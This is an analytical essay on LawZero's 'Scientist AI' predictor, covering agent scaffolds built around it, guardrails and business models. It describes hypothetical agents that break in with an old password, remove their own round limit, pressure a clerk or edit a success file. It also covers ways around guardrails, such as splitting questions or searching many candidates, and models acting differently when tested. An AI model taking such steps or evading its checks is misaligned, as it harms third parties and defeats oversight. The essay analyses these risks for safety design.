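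*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown), proposes building ordinary software that calls a predictor only for work that normal code can't do. The software can check many of the answers before using them, and the operator can usually just turn it off. An ideal predictor works only to make its next prediction accurate, so it has no incentive to protect itself or to hide its reasoning from researchers who examine its internal workings.

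The proposal distinguishes goals in a model's output from goals in the model. A predictor asked to continue a story about a swindler may describe a clever fraud without having any goal of taking money, though a victim of that fraud would still lose money. The proposal says that even an ideal predictor could produce instructions that endanger humanity, but that this is harder to do by accident than with an agent trained to maximise a reward. It outlines possible tests, which were not finished in time for the contest.

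A text predictor can also drift as it builds on its own output. If a scaffold has it play the same character throughout a long task, that character's apparent wishes may influence every step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes prediction as the easiest known training objective for avoiding hidden goals, but warns of potentially fatal problems when a model predicts the output of other AI systems. Logs from commercial agents could help a predictor learn to act but could also cause this problem. If asked what a skilled agent would do next, the predictor might accurately predict a step that a badly behaved agent would take. It is safer to ask whether a step would work, as the scoring loop does.

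Eric Drexler described another way to use such systems. His 2019 report presented advanced AI as a collection of services that perform limited tasks, instead of a single agent with its own goals. He later proposed "open agencies", in which some models suggest plans, others assess them, people choose, and limited systems carry out parts of the chosen plan. He thought dangerous agents might still emerge easily, and perhaps unavoidably. The wholesaler's text generator and predictor could fill two of the roles in an open agency, but its scaffold replaces the people who choose with a line of code. Drexler's approach therefore supports a supervised version of the wholesaler's agent better than an autonomous one.

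### What the scaffold can add

LawZero's own account of agency suggests that the wrapped system does have a goal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. The Predictor is meant to have no such preference. But if the wholesaler rewrote the goal so that the crate should *not* arrive, the scaffold would choose different actions, so the whole system counts as goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that deployment scaffolding can easily make a language model goal-directed when it wasn't before.

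Such a system can choose harmful means even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the text generator proposes logging in to the haulage company's computer system with a password found in an old email. The Predictor gives this a 0.95 chance of producing a delivery date, compared with 0.72 for emailing the company. A scaffold that picks the highest-scoring candidate will break into the system. Another candidate might be to remove the limit of 25 rounds from the scaffold's own code, and a correct prediction could show that this also improves the chance of success. An agent can thus take steps to keep itself running without any wish to survive, because the code picks whichever candidate is most likely to succeed.

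The customer may also have written the wrong goal. The wholesaler wants its brake cables, but its code sets the goal of getting a firm delivery date. The agent could meet that goal by pressuring a junior clerk at the factory into naming a date that nobody intends to keep. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without reinforcement learning.

#### Searching for the guardrail's mistakes

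A guardrail should block many harmful actions, but a wide search makes it more likely that at least one gets through. Suppose the guardrail catches 99% of harmful shortcuts, and the shortcuts usually score higher than honest methods. If the generator proposes one shortcut during a run, that shortcut has a 1% chance of getting through. If it proposes 200, and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%. The scaffold will then probably choose it. This can happen even if the Predictor isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the search finds its mistakes.

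*Using predictors in corrigible systems* warns about this kind of search, arguing that a powerful optimiser with many options will almost inevitably find something strange. It recommends that the software around a predictor should not maximise anything. A customer could follow this advice by accepting the first candidate that scores above 0.6, or by limiting the scaffold to a few ordinary commands. But an interface that returns only probabilities makes maximising an obvious choice, since the customer has to decide between a set of numbers.

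How much of the predictor's safety carries over to the agent therefore depends heavily on the scaffold. If the scaffold only chooses among a dozen ordinary emails, a harmful surprise is unlikely, and the predictor's lack of hidden goals is a real advantage. That advantage is smaller if the scaffold searches thousands of plans and can run any program. Safety also depends on the generator that proposes actions. If the customer uses a model trained as an agent, its harmful tendencies will affect which actions are proposed. LawZero's design can use an untrusted generator because its neutral estimator has to approve the output, but a customer's scaffold may check only whether an action would work.

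### Who runs the guardrail

The guardrail protects people only if it checks the right thing and nobody can remove it. Both depend on who runs it.

| Arrangement | What the guardrail can check | How a customer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs the whole scaffold | The goal, the plan and each action before it happens | Use another supplier |
| Supplier checks its answers | Each question, and perhaps earlier ones from the same account | Divide the plan into innocent questions, or use several accounts |
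| Customer runs the guardrail | Everything the customer chooses to include | Delete a line of code |

If LawZero ran the wholesaler's scaffold, it could see that the agent was about to use a stolen password. It could also stop a harmful sequence of individually harmless steps. But it would have to handle the wholesaler's emails and orders, and would in effect be selling an agent.

If the wholesaler runs the scaffold, LawZero sees only the questions. A direct question might still reveal the plan, because the scoring loop describes the goal, the situation and the proposed action. A customer could conceal more by asking separately whether companies often leave old passwords active and whether delivery dates usually appear in haulage systems, then combining the answers in its own code. The paper treats the history of earlier questions as an optional input to the guardrail's estimate. That history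 would help only with questions that LawZero could connect to each other.

The guardrail also has to estimate how an answer will be used. Suppose the baseline risk is 0.1%. Releasing the answer adds nothing to that risk if a person reads it, but raises it to 2% if an unsupervised agent acts on it. If 30% of the customers who ask this question run such agents, the average risk is 0.67%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the guardrail would refuse everyone, including the 70% who pose no extra risk. If it had a way to identify the customers who run agents, it could answer the others.

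Its definition of harm may also be narrow. The paper's examples include an AI that escapes human oversight or helps one actor accumulate excessive power. A guardrail built to prevent these might allow a minor break-in at a haulage company. A broader definition would require LawZero to judge much more of its customers' ordinary business.

#### Limits on what customers may ask

Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated, but they are optimistic that two constraints would be enough to make a public interface safe. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions and others likely to cause significant harm.

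These constraints would block the wholesaler's original loop, in which the predictor predicts what a competent clerk would do next. In the scoring loop, it predicts whether an email from the scaffold will lead to a delivery date. This is a factual question, but the answer depends on how people at the haulage company behave. If the ban covered only requests to imitate an expert, it would allow the scoring loop, but extending it to every question that depends on human behavior would make the service useless for most business decisions.

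#### Building the safety goal into the agent

Bengio proposes developing an agent's rule for choosing actions together with its guardrail. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk in which he proposed using non-agentic AI to monitor agents, he already suggested that it might be a path to safer agents. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he describes the method, which is to ask a single question about whether an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose the break-in has a 0.95 chance of success but only a 0.05 chance of respecting the safety goal, while the email scores 0.72 and 0.99. If the two results are independent, the break-in has about a 0.05 chance of achieving both, compared with 0.71 for the email, so the agent sends the email.

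Building an agent and its guardrail on the same predictor could also prevent the agent from becoming much more capable than the guardrail, because any improvement in the predictor would improve both. But both would share the predictor's errors. If it underestimates the harm of an action when the agent is planning, it will probably do so again when the guardrail checks that action.

This reply works for an agent that LawZero builds and controls. A customer with its own scaffold writes its own questions, so it can ask only about the delivery date. The break-in then gets the highest score, 0.95, and the scaffold selects it. LawZero could add a safety goal to every answer, but the customer would no longer get the probability it asked for, and an honest forecasting service could hardly make that change in secret.

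### Testing the agent as well as the predictor

Testing a predictor's answers isn't enough for a supplier to show that an agent built on it is safe. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved well in monitored evaluations and differently in use, which they link to the models' ability to recognize a test. A truly disinterested predictor would have no motive to do this. But even if it gave the same honest answers in both settings, the agent could behave differently if someone changed the list of candidates, the rule for choosing between them or the tools available.

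LawZero is still building Scientist AI, so nobody can run this test on the finished system yet. The July paper suggests an experiment that could be run sooner, in which developers would retrain an existing language model with LawZero's data and objective. The researchers think this could provide evidence about safety and accuracy. They could usefully extend it by putting that model and an agent-trained one in the same scaffold and giving both tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as editing the file that records whether the agent has succeeded. They could then increase the number of candidate actions. If the retrained model's agent took the shortcut as often as the other, the search over actions would be the more likely cause. If it rarely did so even with thousands of candidates, researchers would have much better reason to think that customers' agents inherit the predictor's safety.

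## Ways to sell goal-free systems

An organisation with a working predictor can sell it in at least four ways. These differ in who the customers are, how much control the supplier has, and how many agents exist as a result.

| What the supplier sells | Who pays | What the supplier controls | Likely effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare predictor, with wrapping allowed | People who want answers, and firms building agents | Its answers and their price | More home-made agents, some replacing agent-trained ones |
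| A guardrail | Firms that already run agents | Which actions go ahead, while the firm keeps the guardrail connected | Safer agents, and probably more of them |
| An agent built on the predictor | Firms that want work done | The goal, the plan and each action | A safer kind of agent, if the design works |
| A predictor where the law restricts agents | Customers who may not run an agent | Its answers, and perhaps a check for licences | Fewer agents, because of the law |

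### The bare predictor

Some customers would want only answers. When LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, it named drug discovery among the fields where Scientist AI could help. A chemist deciding which of 50 compounds to make first needs only probabilities from the AI, since the chemist will do the laboratory work anyway.

But firms that build agents would pay for most of the calls. In the invented figures for the bicycle wholesaler, each errand costs 4 in calls when an agent runs it and 0.20 when a clerk acts on the answers. If one customer in ten ran an agent, and all customers had the same number of errands, those with agents would provide 69% of the supplier's revenue. A supplier that chose a goal-free design to avoid the dangers of agents would then depend on agents whose code it never sees.

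A supplier can defend this approach by arguing that those customers would otherwise use models trained to act. This defence works only if enough of the new agents replace riskier ones. Suppose an agent built on a predictor is half as risky as one built on a model trained to act. Total risk then falls only if more than half of the predictor-based agents replace a riskier one, because the rest are additional. Nobody has measured the relative risk or the share of agents that are replacements.

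### The guardrail as a complement to agents

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. A LawZero manager hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said companies now use two kinds of monitor. Some are small networks trained to spot particular harms, which a smarter agent may fool. Others are full-size language models, which may be as untrustworthy as the agents they monitor. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A guardrail built on Scientist AI would at least be independent of the agent it checks.

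Two products are complements if improving one increases demand for the other. A guardrail is a complement to agents because it makes them acceptable to customers for whom an agent's mistakes would be too expensive. The invented hospital, where a failed task costs 500, lost 26 per task when it used an agent and gained 29.80 when a person acted on advice. Suppose a guardrail doubles the cost of the agent's calls from 4 to 8 and stops 90% of the failures before they do damage. It also blocks 5% of the tasks that would have succeeded, and each blocked task costs 50 to sort out.

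| Hospital, per task | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of successes (0.76 × 100) | 76 |
| Calls | −8 |
| Failures that get through (0.02 × 500) | −10 |
| Blocked tasks (0.22 × 50) | −11 |
| Share of building cost | −2 |
| Left over | 45 |

The hospital now does better with the agent, so the guardrail has turned it into a buyer of agents. Something similar may happen in real markets. Wiblin suggested that banks and armed forces might buy a safer system even if it were less capable, since many organisations are wary of today's agents. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such fields. If so, some of the guardrail's first buyers would be organisations that had held back from using agents.

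Guardrails can reduce total harm even if the number of agents grows. If a guardrail prevents 90% of serious incidents per agent, total incidents fall as long as the number of agents grows less than tenfold. If it prevents only half, doubling the number of agents cancels the benefit. A supporter of guardrails can therefore accept some growth. But growth is still a bad outcome for someone who wants fewer agents because they displace workers or because society is coming to depend on them.

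Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but a good guardrail would make those systems easier to sell. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he answers that companies are building agents anyway, and that guardrails would reduce the risk while researchers develop something better.

The guardrail also has a technical weakness. Bengio calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because an agent trained separately to get past an imperfect guardrail will find a way. LawZero would not control how another company trains its agent. If that company ran the guardrail during reinforcement learning, training could reward the agent for finding harmful actions that the guardrail misclassifies as safe.

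The Predictor's estimates of its own reliability could help the guardrail reject actions the Predictor can't assess reliably. A contract could also forbid customers from training agents against the guardrail. These measures would make evasion harder, but the contract would be difficult to enforce, and Bengio treats the guardrail as temporary.

### From an alternative to agents to a safer agent

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he described machines with no self and no goals that would be "just pure knowledge machines", according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The February paper had taken the same position, but it already included the guardrail, so the guardrail was not a later concession to the market.

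In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave much more weight to agents than he had before. He said he could have communicated the idea better, because he had focused on predictors as safe oracles when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". LawZero would therefore start with a non-agentic guardrail and then develop an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees.

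He also had a technical reason. About eight months of mathematical work had convinced him that the argument for the predictor's safety could be extended to an agent. But his public message changed unevenly. In his invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio still proposed non-agentic AI as the safer path. Then in July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described agentic extensions as current research.

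LawZero puts the guardrail before the agent because it is easier to get companies to adopt. They can add a guardrail to their existing systems, whereas a new kind of agent would require them to change how they train models. A guardrail can also be useful before the full theory applies, since a rough version may still catch some harmful actions. Bengio thinks the agentic version may take "more years than months".

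#### Cost and proof

Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to train two models. Bengio called this "roughly right". A company that already uses a second full-size model as its monitor pays a similar extra cost. The guardrail could cost less, since Bengio thinks a model specialised in predicting harm needs less computing power. But in 2025 he had said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which limits the saving.

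LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview, and Bengio was negotiating with governments for hundreds of millions. He considered that enough for a proof of concept, but thought a full-scale model trained from scratch would take billions. LawZero planned two kinds of experiment to persuade someone to pay for it:

- Train a small model, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch by LawZero's method and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.
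- Take a larger existing model and continue its training with LawZero's objective, measuring whether deception falls as training proceeds and whether the model keeps its abilities.

The larger model would be closer to something a company could use, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. LawZero has already had trouble with such tests because most of the open-weight models it tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether LawZero's training has made a model less capable or only removed its advantage on the benchmarks.

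#### Why companies have not adopted the design

Bengio believes Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because it would reason more carefully. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest more in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He added that they have the money to try another approach, but competition keeps their attention on small improvements to their existing methods.

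LawZero published the mathematics behind its design in July 2026, so companies now have less reason to misunderstand it. If they continue to ignore the design, the reason may be competition, or they may have read the paper and doubted that the method will work at scale. A successful prototype would help tell these explanations apart.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might be more willing to gamble on a different design. Bengio found this plausible but would rather see a group of governments fund the most advanced systems, so that no single company or country controls them.

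#### Funding and partners since July 2026

Governments have since committed the largest sum. Canada and Germany named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September they committed up to C$300 million (US$216 million), about six times what LawZero had raised from philanthropy by April. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

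LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C. In July, Nvidia had also donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and test parts of Scientist AI.

These are funders and suppliers of computing power, and LawZero does not appear to have announced a paying customer. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. The governments are funding research on a product whose market is untested.

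The funding announcement listed guardrails and scientific research among the expected uses, but not an agent. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the design as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". That is closer to Bengio's 2025 presentation than to the plan he gave 80,000 Hours.

### The agent built on the predictor

If LawZero sold an agent, the wholesaler could hand over the problem of the missing crate and pay for the result. LawZero would run both the scaffold and the guardrail. It would also train the agent, so it could keep the agent from optimising heavily where the guardrail is uncertain, as Bengio plans. A supplier that sells only a guardrail can't do that with someone else's agent.

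Whether this reduces risk depends on which customers buy it. A firm that switches from an agent-trained model may get a safer agent, but a firm that previously relied on a clerk adds to the number of agents in use. LawZero would also join the competition that Bengio blames for companies' recklessness. If its agent were slower or refused more tasks than rivals' agents, customers would press LawZero to loosen the checks.

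Bengio defends the agent on the grounds that companies take risks partly because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive. An agent that was both would give them a commercial reason to choose safety and make it easier for governments to demand it. The argument is strong if the agent works as planned. But LawZero's July safety case was for the Predictor, so it would need a new one for the agent before it could honestly sell the agent as safe.

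Technical safety would not prevent deliberate misuse either. Bengio acknowledges that someone who controlled such a system could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He also worries that a small group could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. LawZero could protect the model from tampering by keeping it on its own computers, but that would concentrate control in LawZero.

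### Predictors where the law restricts agents

A predictor is easier to sell if agents are banned, and being able to buy one reduces what customers lose from the ban. The wholesaler keeps 64 per task with its agent and 52.30 with a clerk using the predictor. Suppose it would keep 35 with a clerk who has no AI. A ban on agents then costs it 29 per task if it can't buy a predictor, but only 11.70 if it can. With a predictor on sale, firms would have less reason to oppose the ban or break it.

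This is the best case for the modest claim about goal-free systems, that predictors make restraint easier and the law imposes it. But a supplier can't build a business on a law that nobody has passed, and governments fear that strict rules would help their rivals. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*.

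Bengio points out that governments changed course very quickly at the start of the pandemic, once the public took the danger seriously. Narrower rules might also come sooner than a general ban. For example, a banking regulator could require a person to approve every loan, which would create demand for systems that make good forecasts but don't act on them.

Only a law against autonomy itself would protect a supplier that sold nothing but answers. Bengio has proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate others and share the benefits. That treaty could permit any agent that met its safety standard. If an agentic Scientist AI met the standard, it would compete with the bare predictor, and the treaty would have created a market for safer agents.

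### Whether a supplier can resist selling the agent

The wholesaler's figures also show how much a supplier could gain by selling an agent. Per task, the agent brings the wholesaler 80 from successes and costs it 10 from failures, so it is worth 70 before the wholesaler pays for calls or code. The wholesaler will buy a finished agent only if the price leaves it at least as well off as its best alternative would. The table ignores rival suppliers and the supplier's own costs.

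| | Revenue per task from answers | Highest price per task for a finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer can wrap the predictor | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Customer cannot wrap the predictor | 0.20 | 17.70 |

A customer who can build its own agent will pay only a little more for a finished one, because buying saves only the cost of building, while a customer who can't build one will pay much more. A supplier that prevented wrapping would therefore have the strongest incentive to sell an agent itself, since one that allowed wrapping would already be earning most of the money. Competition from other companies' agents would lower the 17.70, but it would also threaten the supplier's sales of answers.

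As a non-profit, LawZero has some protection from this temptation. It chose that form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic quotes the organisation as saying that if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". Two LawZero managers declined to discuss the potential profits.

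LawZero is a non-profit, yet it is planning an agent. Bengio wants companies to adopt a safer design, and companies are building agents. His reasons have little to do with revenue, so being a non-profit does not remove the pressure to build agents. A non-profit can turn down money more easily than it can accept having no influence. Its legal form can also change, as it did at OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and now sells agents.

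Public funding could help a supplier avoid selling agents, since governments can pay for research that customers would not. They could also make a grant conditional on selling no agents. But the Canadian ministers who backed LawZero also spoke of jobs, technological independence and helping industry to compete, and governments with those aims may not want a supplier to leave the most profitable products to American companies.

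A supplier would also have to decide which services still count as selling answers. Bengio notes that a guardrail already makes a choice, because it accepts or rejects each action. If it rejected the wholesaler's email, the wholesaler would ask which email would pass. The supplier could respond by ranking several drafts, then start writing the best email it can, and eventually send it too.
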